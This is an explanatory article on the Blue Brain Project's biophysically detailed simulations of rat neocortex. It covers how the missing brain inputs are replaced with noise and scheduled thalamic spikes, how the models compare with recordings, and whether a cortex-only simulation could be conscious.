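# Detailed simulations of the neocortex and whether they could be conscious

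## Cortical columns, the Blue Brain Project and what counts as a conscious subject

A detailed simulation of the neocortex is a computer model that tracks the electrical activity of a patch of brain tissue cell by cell. Each model neuron has its own branching shape and its own set of ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross a cell's membrane. The best-known models came from the Blue Brain Project, which ran at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland from 2005 to 2024 and began with the cortex of young rats. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, suggested more than once that a good enough copy of a brain might be conscious. Whether he was right depends on what consciousness requires, which nobody has settled, and on how much of a brain the copy includes. The Blue Brain models of cortex have no brainstem or body, and in most of them the thalamus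 is only a source of input.

### The neocortex and what lies beneath it

The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, smooth in rats and heavily folded in humans. In rats it is between one and a half and two millimetres thick. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. Its neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are brief voltage pulses. A spike travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, the points of contact with other cells. Most synapses are on the receiving cell's dendrites, the branches that collect its input.

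A spike from an excitatory neuron makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, and a spike from an inhibitory neuron makes it less likely. Most excitatory neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which Markram (2006) put at 75 to 80 per cent of all cortical neurons. The rest are mostly inhibitory interneurons, of which he counted more than 30 types by shape and electrical behaviour. The layers differ in their cells and connections. Layer 4, which is thick in sensory areas, receives much of the input from outside the cortex. Layer 5 contains large pyramidal cells whose dendrites reach almost to the surface and whose axons carry signals down to other parts of the brain.

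That outside input comes largely through the thalamus, a paired structure deep in the brain. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through it to the cortex, which sends many fibres back, forming loops. The brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, contains clusters of neurons that regulate arousal. Their axons spread widely, some to the thalamus and some straight to the cortex, and release chemicals such as noradrenaline and serotonin that change how readily whole populations of cells respond. Neurologists agree that damage to a small region of the upper brainstem can leave a person in a coma with the cortex intact, but they disagree about whether the brainstem contributes to experience directly or only activates the cortex, which then produces experience on its own.

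### The column and its critics

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the touch-sensitive cortex of cats. Neurons directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin, while neurons a little to one side might respond to another, such as the movement of a joint. He proposed that the cortex consists of vertical columns of cells that work together. A stronger version of the idea soon developed, in which the whole neocortex repeats a single circuit thousands or millions of times. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), a magazine profile of the Blue Brain Project, presented the column this way, as the cortex's basic computational unit, with the same basic structure in mice and humans. In an interview for *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010), Markram called it the elementary processor behind human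 perception, attention and memory.

Many neuroscientists doubt this. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of work in their 2005 paper *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. Their main evidence came from the visual cortex, where some species have stripes of cells that favour one eye or the other. Other species lack the stripes, which can also vary between individuals of the same species, and no visual ability seems to depend on having them. Researchers had also come to use the word "column" for several different things, from clusters of cells with similar responses to the patches where incoming fibres end. The dispute continued while the Blue Brain team was building its model. The project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists a June 2008 journal article on the debate about how large functional columns are and where they lie.

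The team's models do not depend on the strong claim, because the team defines its column anatomically. Markram took the column's width, about half a millimetre, from the spread of the dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells. He reasoned that a neuron needs a certain volume of neighbours around it before its inputs resemble natural ones. A column defined this way is a block of convenient size, and living cortex generally has no boundary where the block ends. The whisker area of rodent cortex comes closest to an exception, with a visible cluster of layer 4 cells for each whisker. The number of neurons also changed, from about 10,000 in the 2006 plan to some 31,000 in the column the project published in 2015.

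The anatomy therefore gives no reason to think that a single column is the smallest piece of cortex that might have an experience of its own. The modellers chose the column's boundary, and their choice cut off most of the inputs that its cells would receive in an animal.

### Detailed neurons and point neurons

Most simulations of brain tissue use point-neuron models, in which each cell is a single unit without dendrites. The unit adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A biophysically detailed simulation instead divides every neuron into many short compartments and computes the voltage and ion currents in each, and the current flowing between neighboring compartments. An input far out on a dendrite can then have a different effect from the same input near the cell body, and two inputs on one branch can interact before either reaches the rest of the cell. Lehrer gave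 a figure of 400 compartments for one Blue Brain neuron. According to the Blue Brain Project's later *FAQ*, simulating a single neuron requires solving around 20,000 differential equations, and the simulation advances in steps of one fortieth of a millisecond.

Blue Brain built on established methods. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the ion currents behind the spike in 1952, and Wilfrid Rall later worked out how current spreads through branching dendrites. By the time Blue Brain began, Roger Traub and colleagues had combined the two in a model of 3,650 neurons with about 100 compartments each. Markram called it the state of the art and set out to exceed it in scale and detail. Traub's model, though much smaller, included neurons of the thalamus, which the Blue Brain column left out. The Lausanne team later built a separate model of part of the mouse thalamus, with 14,000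 neurons, and published it in 2023.

Markram defended this level of detail by arguing that a modeller who starts from a function can engineer it in many ways and cannot tell which of them the brain uses, a problem avoided by starting from the biology. Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, took the opposite approach with Spaun, a model of 2.5 million simpler neurons that can copy lists of numbers and do easy arithmetic, and makes some of the same memory errors as people. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reports his view that Markram's approach might leave people baffled at so much effort spent on something that "doesn't do anything".

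The quarrel turned personal in 2009, when Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain that used much simpler neurons. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, copying in reporters, and called the announcement a scam. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies the brain's wiring, reprinted the letter in a book excerpt, which Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. He accepted that Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic, but pointed out that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, and that Markram's project, like Modha's, had no well-defined criterion of success. The project's later papers partly answered him on cortical activity by comparing the models with recordings from living animals, but it still has no such criterion for consciousness.

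### From one column to four million neurons

EPFL and IBM signed their agreement in June 2005, and the project started on 1 July with one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers, which gave it its name. The project chose what to model for practical reasons. Slices of brain from a two-week-old rat survive well in a dish and are easy to see into, and Markram's laboratory had already spent ten years recording from them. Markram told Kushner that he preferred the neocortex because its order made it tractable, whereas neurons in the brainstem come in all kinds of shapes. The models therefore left out the brainstem partly for convenience, and nobody had first shown that a brain could do without one.

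Accounts differ on when the first column was finished because the project developed it in stages. The team ran a version with simplified neurons in the summer of 2006 and announced an initial model of the rat column on 26 November 2007, at the end of the project's first phase. Other scientists could not examine a version in full until Markram and 81 co-workers published the 2015 column in *Cell*, with a companion paper on an algorithm that predicts the positions of its nearly 40 million synapses. The 2024 somatosensory model, which appeared in *eLife* after preprints in 2023, extended the method to eight subregions of the rat's touch cortex and 4.2 million neurons.

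Between these dates Markram had pursued a much larger plan, to simulate a whole human brain. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which he had conceived, for one of its two flagship research grants. The Blue Brain team led the project for two years. In 2016 a restructuring spread the money for simulation among other kinds of neuroscience. According to the FAQ, no project to simulate the human brain is now under way.

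His forecasts were too optimistic. In 2008 he expected to have a complete simulated rat brain in about two years and then install it in a robot rat, and in 2010 he thought a human brain could be simulated within ten years if the money came. The 2024 somatosensory model has about 2 per cent of the 200 million neurons he attributed to a rat's brain.

The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. Its goal had been to finish with a first draft of an entire mouse brain. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes detailed models of most parts of that brain and simplified models of the areas that scientists know less well. In 2025 Markram and his wife Kamila, also a neuroscientist, launched the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit foundation that makes the software, data and models available through online "virtual laboratories", where researchers from outside the project can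 run and alter the models. In an interview for The Innovator's *Henry Markram On Brain-Based AGI*, shortly before the Davos meeting of January 2026, Markram said the existing models covered parts of the mouse and rat brains and small pieces of the human brain.

### What Markram said about consciousness

In 2008, Markram told Lehrer that a brain built right would do everything. Lehrer asked whether this included self-consciousness, and Markram replied, "When I say everything, I mean everything." In the same conversation, he described consciousness as a massive exchange of information among brain cells and said he did not know why a precise model of that exchange wouldn't generate a conscious mind.

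Two years later Markram was more careful. He told Kushner that consciousness was an emergent phenomenon, comparable to the change from a liquid to a gas, and that it was very hard to say how much detail a model would need before it appeared. By then the simulated column had produced gamma oscillations, a rhythm of 40 to 80 cycles per second that no one had programmed in. Markram mentioned a famous theory that this rhythm is the basis of consciousness, but said he did not think Blue Brain was conscious "at this point".

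By 2012 Markram was disowning the first remark. When Pallensen asked him about it by email, he replied that people had misunderstood him and that he had meant everything scientists can measure should go into one unifying model (Pallensen, 2012, *Did the Universe Evolve the "Blue Brain Project" to Become Aware of Itself?*). This explanation is hard to reconcile with the exchange as Lehrer printed it, where the question was specifically about self-consciousness. A year later Markram conceded to National Geographic that he was partly to blame for the belief that his model would one day speak, and said the aim was to organise data.

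The project's FAQ goes further and denies that simulating consciousness was ever a goal. It says that nobody knows what consciousness needs. By its account, a sufficient simulation is decades or centuries away if every atomic interaction in the brain matters, but something that looks like consciousness might appear sooner if only the basic interactions between neurons matter. The FAQ also says, without giving an argument, that simulating consciousness "is not the same as consciousness itself". In 2008 the obstacle had been a shortage of detail, but if this claim is right, even a fully detailed simulation could be without experience.

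Through all the revisions, Markram continued to think that failure would be informative. He told Lehrer that failing to create a conscious computer would be just as interesting as succeeding, perhaps more so, because scientists would then have to ask what was missing. He also told Pallensen that if consciousness does not emerge from a model with all the measurable detail, "then we will know that it takes more".

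This experiment would be informative only if someone could tell whether the simulation was conscious, and it is not clear that anyone could. A block of rat cortex cannot report an experience, and a simulated block without a body cannot react physically either. Even if everyone agreed that the simulation felt nothing, there would be several possible explanations, each with different implications for neuroscience. The model might lack some detail inside its neurons, the missing brainstem might be essential, or computing what a brain does might not produce consciousness.

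### Two questions and two cases

Even without a test for consciousness, one can work out what each theory of consciousness implies. Consciousness here means experience, such as feeling a touch or seeing a colour, and need not include the self-consciousness that Lehrer asked about. A *candidate subject* is a system that could have experience according to a given theory. The same simulation may be a candidate under one theory and ruled out under another, and being a candidate does not establish that it is conscious.

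Whether a neocortex could be conscious on its own is a separate question from whether a computer could be conscious. It would arise even for biological tissue, if surgeons could separate a neocortex from the thalamus, brainstem and body, keep its cells alive, and stimulate it so that it stayed active. Some theories imply that this neocortex could have experiences, and others imply that it could not. The question also applies to engineering proposals to copy only the neocortex. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the company Numenta, wants to base intelligent machines on the neocortex and leave out the older parts of the brain.

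Even if modellers simulated a complete rat, with a brainstem, whiskers and a cage to explore, it would still be unclear whether a computer that calculates what the rat's cells would do thereby has the rat's experiences or only a very good description of them.

Someone who believes that experience depends on living tissue might accept the surgeons' isolated cortex as a candidate for consciousness and reject every program. Someone who believes instead that a brainstem must arouse the cortex might accept the simulated rat and reject any isolated cortex, living or simulated. A cortex-only simulation, one with cortical neurons but no working thalamus, brainstem or body, is a candidate only if both beliefs are wrong.

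It also matters whether the simulation in question is an existing model or an idealised one. Existing models, such as the 2015 column and the 2024 somatosensory model, cover a small part of a cortex or simplify a larger part. The project describes its mouse tissue models as averages, "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". The idealised cortical simulation is a thought experiment for testing theories. It would reproduce every relevant process of a whole cortex, whatever those processes turn out to be.

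More data and bigger computers may remove an objection that applies only to the existing models, for example because they have too few neurons or their connections never change. Better modelling of the cortex cannot answer an objection that also applies to the idealised simulation. A theory that accepts the idealised simulation as a candidate subject may still reject a model of 31,000 neurons from the touch cortex of a two-week-old rat.

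## What replaces the rest of the brain in the simulation

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the paper on the 2024 somatosensory model, reports that the initial simulations "produced no activity" and that the modellers had to compensate for missing excitatory input from neurons outside the model. A resting model neuron does not fire until something raises its voltage far enough, and its neighbours can do that only by firing themselves. In an animal, axons from the rest of the brain supply this input all the time. The form and amount of the artificial input that replaces it affect everything the simulated tissue does afterwards.

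### How many synapses are missing

Synapses from neurons inside the modelled block are called intrinsic, and those from neurons outside it are called extrinsic. In the 2015 column, the team's algorithm for predicting where synapses form placed about 37 million intrinsic ones. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimated from the room left on the dendrites that axons from outside would form another 147 million, assuming 1.1 synapses per thousandth of a millimetre. The model therefore supplies about 20 per cent of the column's synapses, or about 1,150 of the roughly 5,900 that an average neuron should have.

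The team independently checked the total by counting synapses in electron microscope images. The density they found implies 182 million synapses in a block of this size, close to the predicted 184 million. This supports the total, but the split still depends on the algorithm.

The column includes fibres from the thalamus, but they form only about 2 million synapses, or 1 per cent of the total. Most of the missing axons would come from other cortical neurons, some just beyond the edge of the block and some in distant areas. A larger piece of cortex should therefore contain more of its own input. Isbister and colleagues estimated that a block of seven columns is missing about seven times as many synapses as it contains, so the intrinsic share is about 1 / (1 + 7), or 12.5 per cent. For the full region, they estimated about twice as many missing as present, a share of about 33 per cent. *A connectome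 manipulation framework*, a paper on software for rewiring the model, puts the seven-column block at over 210,000 neurons and over 400 million synapses.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses present | Synapses missing (estimate) | Intrinsic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 column | 31,000 | 37 million | 147 million | 20% |
| Seven columns of the 2024 model | over 210,000 | over 400 million | about 2.8 billion | 12.5% |
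| Full 2024 somatosensory model | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | about 26 billion | 33% |

It seems odd that seven columns have a smaller intrinsic share than one, but this is probably because the estimates used different methods. The 2015 estimate was based on the room for synapses on the dendrites, and the later ones on a published map of long-range connections in the mouse brain. The two later figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Dividing synapses by neurons gives about 1,900 intrinsic synapses per neuron in the seven-column block and 3,100 in the full region, so the stated ratios imply totals of about 15,000 and 9,400 synapses per neuron, which should be similar. The shares are rough guides at best, but all of them are consistent with the remark in *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, a study that used the seven-column block, that the block's neurons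 "still lacked most of their synapses".

### From a steady current to random input

In the 2015 column, the team injected a steady current into the body of every cell. They set the current as a percentage of the minimum needed to make that neuron fire, and used about 100 per cent in the runs meant to resemble a living animal. Each synapse also released a little transmitter, the chemical that carries signals between neurons, at random times, as real synapses do. The current held the cells close to firing, and the random releases and local connections determined when they fired.

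Later studies of the same column represented the rest of the brain in at least two other ways. *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics* replaced the steady current with a noisy one, which stood in for both the missing long-range connections and the missing neuromodulators (arousal chemicals such as acetylcholine). Ramaswamy, Colangelo and Markram (2018), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits*, kept a steady current and raised the rate of random release at excitatory synapses, layer by layer, to stand in for input from the thalamus and other regions below the cortex.

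For the 2024 model, Isbister and colleagues injected a fluctuating conductance. A conductance measures how easily current flows through the membrane, and real synapses work by changing it. The fluctuations follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard way of describing a quantity that random kicks disturb and that drifts back towards an average:

dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √(2σ²/τ) · ξ(t)

Here g is the conductance at a given moment, g₀ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation. ξ(t) is white noise, which varies randomly and independently from one moment to the next. The first term pulls g back towards g₀, and the time constant τ determines how quickly. The method comes from work by Alain Destexhe and colleagues in 2001, and modellers use it widely. For example, *Reconstructing neuronal circuitry from parallel spike trains* applies the same equation in an unrelated network too small to generate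 all its own input.

The current that enters the cell is g multiplied by the difference between the cell's voltage and the voltage at which an excitatory synapse stops passing current. The current shrinks as the cell approaches that voltage, and the added conductance makes the membrane leakier, as heavy synaptic input would in a real cell. Because a large neuron needs more input than a small one, the team set g₀ and σ as percentages of each cell's resting conductance. The injected conductance is always excitatory because the modellers judged that the inhibitory neurons inside the tissue provide enough inhibition.

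This substitute differs from a real brain in two ways. First, each neuron receives independent random input, whereas a single thalamic fibre in the 2015 model contacts about 900 neurons and gives them all the same spikes. Second, the input arrives at the cell body, so most of it bypasses the dendrites that the modellers carefully reproduced. Isbister and colleagues acknowledge both problems and predict that more realistic input would make the neurons' spontaneous firing more correlated.

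Other groups already deliver the input away from the cell body. *In-silico EEG biomarkers of reduced inhibition in human cortical microcircuits in depression* describes a model of human cortex with random input halfway along each dendritic tree and at five more points up the main trunk of every pyramidal cell. The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex receives outside input through synapses on the dendrites.

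### Three settings and a fitted firing rate

Different cells need different amounts of input. When Isbister and colleagues tried a single value for all of them, some populations fired heavily while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in bursts. They therefore sorted the neurons into nine populations, by layer and by whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, and wrote an algorithm to find the right mean input for each. In each round, the algorithm runs ten simulations of 6.5 seconds, compares the firing rates with a set of targets and corrects the inputs. It found suitable inputs within five rounds.

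Three settings apply to the whole model. *Extracellular calcium* is the concentration of calcium in the fluid around the cells. It controls how reliably a spike releases transmitter at a synapse. The team used 1.05 to 1.1 millimolar, which is close to measurements from living brains, whereas experiments on brain slices typically use 2 millimolar. The *noise ratio* is the standard deviation of a neuron's input (σ) divided by the mean of that input (g₀). At a ratio of 0.4, a neuron whose mean input is 10 per cent of its resting conductance receives fluctuations with a standard deviation of 4 per cent of that conductance.

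The *target firing-rate fraction* is the firing rate the team aimed for in the simulated tissue, divided by the rate in published recordings from animals. Electrodes outside the cells tend to pick up busy neurons and miss quiet ones, which inflates the published averages, so the team aimed for lower rates. If a population fires once per second in the recordings, a fraction of 0.3 means aiming for about one spike every three seconds. For most of their experiments, the team used a calcium concentration of 1.05 millimolar, a noise ratio of 0.4 and a fraction of 0.3. Other combinations produce activity ranging from loosely related spikes to network-wide bursts.

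The algorithm adjusts the input until the average firing rates are correct, so those averages are not evidence that the model is realistic. The size of the inputs is better evidence. The populations that needed the most injected conductance were generally those missing the most synapses, according to a separate estimate that the algorithm had not used. The injected input therefore seems to replace what the missing axons would have supplied, at least on average.

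In a further experiment, the team rewired the inhibitory neurons to match a recent electron microscope map of mouse cortex, which changed the firing rates. They then ran the calibration again, giving the inhibitory cells more outside input, and the rates returned to their targets. Two different circuits can therefore reach the same average rates with different artificial input, so the averages alone can't show which circuit is closer to the animal's. The Allen Institute's modellers also adjusted their model to match recorded rates, but they did it by tuning the strengths of the internal synapses. Isbister and colleagues fixed those strengths using measurements of single connections, which left only ten free parameters, all describing the outside input.

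They also measured how much of the simulated cortex's activity comes from interactions between its own neurons. They compared its normal firing with its firing when they disconnected the neurons from one another but kept injecting noise. Disconnecting the neurons made the least difference near the surface and the most in the deep layers, so the injected noise accounts for more of the activity near the surface.

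### Thalamic fibres without a thalamus

The random conductance carries no information about the outside world. To simulate a touch, the team uses a separate set of model fibres that enter the cortex where axons from the thalamus would. These fibres have no thalamic neurons at the other end and deliver spikes at times the modellers set before the run begins.

To simulate the flick of a whisker, the team took those times from recordings of thalamic neurons in anaesthetised rats. The original experimenters had moved each whisker for three milliseconds, but the cortical recordings the team wanted to match came from two-millisecond flicks, so the team compressed the later part of the thalamic response. They then activated 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the fibres leading to the central column, ten times at one-second intervals. A second stimulus came from awake mice moving their whiskers against an object.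 Both stimuli involve whiskers, but the modelled region is the part of the rat's touch cortex that does not serve them.

In a living brain, many neurons in layer 6 send axons back to the thalamus and influence what it transmits next. The simulated layer 6 cells also fire, but their spikes reach no thalamus, so the simulated cortex cannot change the timing of the thalamic spikes it receives. The recorded spike times may still reflect such feedback, since the thalamus of the rat in the experiment was connected to its cortex.

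The simulation also has no body, which breaks a longer loop in the same way. A mouse that brushes an object can push harder or pull its whiskers back, and either movement changes what it feels next. The simulation copies the thalamic spikes from such a touch but not the movement that produced them. Layer 5 axons that would run to the brainstem and spinal cord have nothing to control, and the cortex receives no signals from heartbeat, breathing or hunger.

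Modellers can also replace some of the missing neuromodulators with settings. Acetylcholine reaches the cortex mainly from the basal forebrain, a group of nuclei beneath it, and its level is high in wakefulness and low in deep sleep. Ramaswamy, Colangelo and Markram added its known effects to the 2015 column, where it makes neurons easier to excite and weakens the synapses between neighbours. Low concentrations produced slow, synchronised rhythms, and high concentrations produced faster, less synchronised firing, although the team had not tuned the model to do this. This suggests that a cortex without a brainstem or basal forebrain can still respond to a chemical signal of arousal if someone provides it. In the simulation, the experimenters chose the concentration, and the column could not change it.

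Calcium around the cells of a living cortex rises to about 1.2 or 1.3 millimolar as an animal falls asleep, so modellers can imitate part of the change from waking to sleep by raising the simulation's calcium setting, without simulating any neuromodulator.

### Models that include a thalamus

Modellers can simulate the loop between cortex and thalamus. Sean Hill and Giulio Tononi did so in 2005, in *Modeling Sleep and Wakefulness in the Thalamocortical System*, with some 65,000 point neurons representing parts of two visual areas and the thalamic nuclei connected to them. In its waking mode, the model's neurons fired irregularly and responded selectively to visual patterns. An increase in the potassium leak from the neurons, which in an animal results from a fall in neuromodulators, was enough to switch the model to the slow oscillations of sleep. The model had a working thalamus but no brainstem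 to control the leak, so Hill and Tononi changed it themselves.

Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman's *Large-Scale Model of Mammalian Thalamocortical Systems* (2008) describes a simulation of a million neurons, each with a few compartments, and almost half a billion synapses. Its long-range wiring was based on scans of a human brain. The model produced rhythms and travelling waves that nobody had built in. Adding a single spike could change the firing of the whole network within about half a second.

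The Blue Brain team also built a separate model of the thalamus in their usual level of detail. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* (Iavarone, Simko and colleagues, 2023) describes its 14,000 neurons, joined by 6 million synapses. The model covers the part of the thalamus that handles touch and the reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory cells around the thalamus. It reproduced activity from both wakefulness and sleep, and interactions within the thalamus explained why spindles, short bursts of rhythm typical of sleep, grow and then fade. This time the cortex appears only as a set of incoming fibres. The project had detailed models of both the cortex and the thalamus, but they came from different species, and in these two papers each ran without the other.

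Joining them would involve more than adding a missing source of spikes. The thalamus responds to the cortex differently depending on its own state, and a list of spike times fixed in advance cannot reproduce this. *A multi-scale study of thalamic state-dependent responsiveness* models the average activity of thalamic populations. In the model's sleep-like state, the thalamus hardly reacted to input, and only strong and prolonged signals from the cortex could push it into irregular firing for a while.

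### Living cortex without its inputs

A hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, creates a living counterpart to the isolated cortex. Surgeons disconnect much of the cortex on one side from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. For *Hemispherotomy Leads to Persistent Sleep-Like Slow Waves in the Isolated Cortex of Awake Humans* (2025), Michele Colombo and colleagues recorded the brain waves of ten children before and after the operation. While the children were awake, the disconnected cortex produced large slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia, and it was still doing so months or years later. The tissue had been diseased before the operation, and the recordings cannot show whether it has any experience.

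The silence of the Blue Brain model in its first runs is therefore weak evidence about what a whole cortex would do by itself. Size may explain part of the difference. Igor Timofeev and colleagues reported in 2000 that small isolated slabs of cat cortex, 10 millimetres by 6, fired in brief bursts separated by silences of up to a minute, while larger isolated pieces came closer to the regular slow rhythm of intact sleeping cortex. The model's seven-column block is only about 1.5 millimetres across, and a calibration run lasts only 6.5 seconds. Living tissue can also adjust its synapses and excitability over the weeks after it loses its input, but the model cannot.

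Once the modellers add the substitute input, the simulated tissue no longer corresponds to the disconnected hemisphere. They adjust the input so that the tissue fires at rates based on recordings from intact animals, and the simulation therefore imitates a piece of cortex still attached to a brain. It is cortex-only in that all its simulated neurons are cortical, but even the cortex is incomplete, because the models leave out the supporting cells called glia and the direct electrical contacts between some neurons. Random noise, a few settings and a schedule of thalamic spikes replace the rest of the brain. They can keep the cortex active but cannot respond to it. A theory of consciousness that requires only the right activity in the cortex could treat these substitutes as just a way to sustain that activity, but a theory that requires an exchange between the cortex and the structures beneath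 it could not, however closely the activity matched the recordings.

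## Which cortical activity the Blue Brain models reproduce

Even if consciousness requires only the right activity in the cortex, a simulation would have to reproduce that activity to be conscious. The Blue Brain team has compared its simulations with recordings from brain slices, from anaesthetised rats and, less often, from awake mice. The match is good for brief, simple events such as the response to a flicked whisker, but less secure for activity across the whole touch region. None of the comparisons tests whether the simulated tissue could use a touch to guide behaviour.

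### Bursts and irregular firing in the 2015 column

Markram and colleagues first checked that the 2015 column behaved like the brain slices that had supplied most of its data. They joined seven columns side by side into a sheet less than a quarter of a millimetre thick, with 139,834 neurons. With calcium at 2 millimolar, the level used for slices, the sheet fired in bursts about once a second, much as real slices do. In a single column, each burst started in layer 5, spread down to layer 6 and then travelled up towards the surface.

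They then lowered the calcium to 1 millimolar, roughly the level in a living brain. The bursts disappeared, and the neurons fired irregularly and mostly out of step. The team tested this in real tissue by placing slices of cortex on a grid of 60 electrodes and changing the calcium in the bath. The slices also switched from slow bursts to irregular firing. This is some of the best evidence for the model, because the simulation came before the experiment.

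The switch happens because lower calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. In the model, lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimolar reduced the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory responses by a factor of about 3.5. Above a certain concentration, inhibition is too weak to stop excitation from amplifying itself. In columns built with data from five different animals, the switch occurred between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar. At 2 millimolar, four thalamic fibres firing together were enough to set off an all-or-nothing wave through a block of seven columns. At 1.25 millimolar, the response grew with the number of fibres and stayed near its origin.

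The team also simulated several published experiments on living animals, without adjusting the column to fit the results. They imitated a whisker flick by making 60 thalamic fibres fire once. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells responded first, much as in anaesthetised rats. However, fewer cells reduced their firing after the flick than in the rats. Some neurons fired in time with the rest of the column and others fired independently of it, as another group had found in living animals, though the share that fired in time was somewhat higher in the simulation. Groups of three layer 5 cells fired in precisely timed sequences after a stimulus, as they do in living cortex.

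These runs all used a calcium level close to the switch, in most cases 1.25 millimolar, although Markram and colleagues give 0.9 to 1.1 as the range in living animals. They looked for the timed sequences at 1.0 and found none, which they take to mean that living cortex works close to the switch. Alternatively, the column may have needed unrealistically high calcium to make up for something else it lacked. The 2024 somatosensory model produces realistic whisker responses at 1.05 millimolar, so later improvements seem to have removed the problem, at least for that test.

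In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, cortical neurons alternate between an UP state, in which they fire, and a DOWN state, in which they are nearly silent. Markram and colleagues report that the column did not reproduce these states, and suggest that the alternation may need the thalamus, other cortical areas, neuromodulators or neurons that generate their own rhythms. The column's bursts at high calcium reproduce activity seen in brain slices in a dish rather than sleep, although they superficially resemble the alternation.

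Markram and colleagues also claim that a single column is the smallest network that can process information as the neocortex does. Their evidence is that as they simulated larger blocks, the switch came at lower calcium and the clusters of cells at the block's centre fired less in step, until both measures levelled off at about the size of one column. This shows that a column is large enough for those two properties to settle, which is a much weaker claim.

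### Chaotic background activity and reliable responses

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, measured how quickly two simulations of the same column diverge. They saved the complete state of the 2015 column during spontaneous activity and restarted it twice with different random numbers. These numbers determine, among other things, whether a spike releases transmitter at a given synapse. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the effect of the shared starting state was no longer measurable.

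They then fixed the random numbers, so that two runs would otherwise be identical, and added one spike to one neuron in one of the runs. The runs still diverged, but more slowly. A current so small that it moved most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond eventually had the same effect. The column's activity is therefore chaotic, in the sense that a tiny disturbance eventually changes the whole pattern of spikes. A single added spike also did this in Izhikevich and Edelman's much simpler thalamocortical model.

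Responses to a stimulus were far more orderly. The team gave the column the same thalamic spikes 30 times, using recordings from living animals during whisker movement. Some neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in every repetition. This is surprising because thalamic fibres make up only 7 per cent of the connections onto layer 4 neurons and less than 3 per cent in layer 6. To find the source of this reliability, Nolte and colleagues kept the thalamic input but replaced the spikes each neuron received from its neighbours with a recording of spontaneous activity. The response became much weaker, and only cells close to the thalamic synapses became more reliable than they were without a stimulus. The connections within the cortex that produce the chaos also spread and amplify the reliable response.

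The thalamic spikes were identical on every repetition, which would not happen in an animal, so the results give an upper limit on reliability. Reliability rose sharply at calcium concentrations near 1.25 millimolar, and at higher concentrations the column began to fire in all-or-nothing bursts.

If chaos makes two runs of the same column diverge within tens of milliseconds, nobody can expect a simulation to reproduce an animal's individual spikes for much longer than that. Modellers can only test whether its activity has realistic averages, timing and patterns of response.

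### Firing rates and whisker responses in the 2024 model

A match with real cortex proves less if the modellers used the same measurement to set up the model. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes comparisons with and without this overlap. The team had fitted the average firing rate of each population, but not how firing was distributed among its cells. In 50-second runs of the seven-column block, a few neurons fired often and most fired rarely or never, a long-tailed pattern also seen in recordings from living cortex. The share of neurons that fired at all ranged from 6.6 to 42.5 per cent across cell types.

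To test responses to touch, the team tried 72 combinations of the three settings (calcium, noise ratio and target firing-rate fraction) and the number of active thalamic fibres. They compared the simulated responses with recordings from anaesthetised rats. A combination passed if every population with suitable data responded no more than 10 milliseconds later than in the rats, and if its response then fell to half its peak no more than 10 milliseconds late, fell to a quarter no more than 40 milliseconds late, and did not rise again. Twenty-one of the 72 combinations passed.

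The limits are only upper bounds, so a response that came too early or faded too fast would also pass. The team used timing and decay to choose among the settings, so the good agreement on timing in the remaining 21 is partly a result of selection. One of the *eLife* reviewers also pointed out that the delays probably depend largely on distance and on the number of synapses a signal has to cross, so getting them right is not a demanding test of the network.

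The size of the response is better evidence, since it played no part in the selection. Isbister and colleagues measured it as the peak firing rate divided by the rate before the stimulus. For many of the combinations that passed, it was close to the value measured in the rats. The inhibitory populations matched well, while excitatory cells responded slightly too strongly in layers 2 and 3 and slightly too weakly in layers 4 and 5. This comparison is not completely independent either, because the team chose the strength of the thalamic synapses onto excitatory layer 5 cells partly based on the firing that a stimulus produced.

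Few neurons took part in each response, and most of those fired only once, as in living animals. A heading in the paper gives the share of responding neurons as 2 to 9 per cent, but the text below it gives around 10 to 20 per cent, the range experimenters have reported from whisker cortex.

In layer 4 of the model, inhibitory cells also responded too late and excitatory cells stayed active too long. The team suspects that the way it modelled thalamic connections caused these errors. In the model, a thalamic fibre is equally likely to contact any dendrite within its target layers, but real fibres may have stronger connections with fast-spiking inhibitory cells than with other inhibitory types.

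All the combinations that passed had low firing rates. Results were most robust when the target was between 10 and 50 per cent of the published rates. Isbister and colleagues conclude that the published rates are too high, perhaps by a factor of three. An older estimate by other researchers also put true rates lower, at 10 to 30 per cent of the recorded ones. The team also cites a study of simulated electrodes that found 30 per cent, but that study used the same cortical model, so it isn't independent support.

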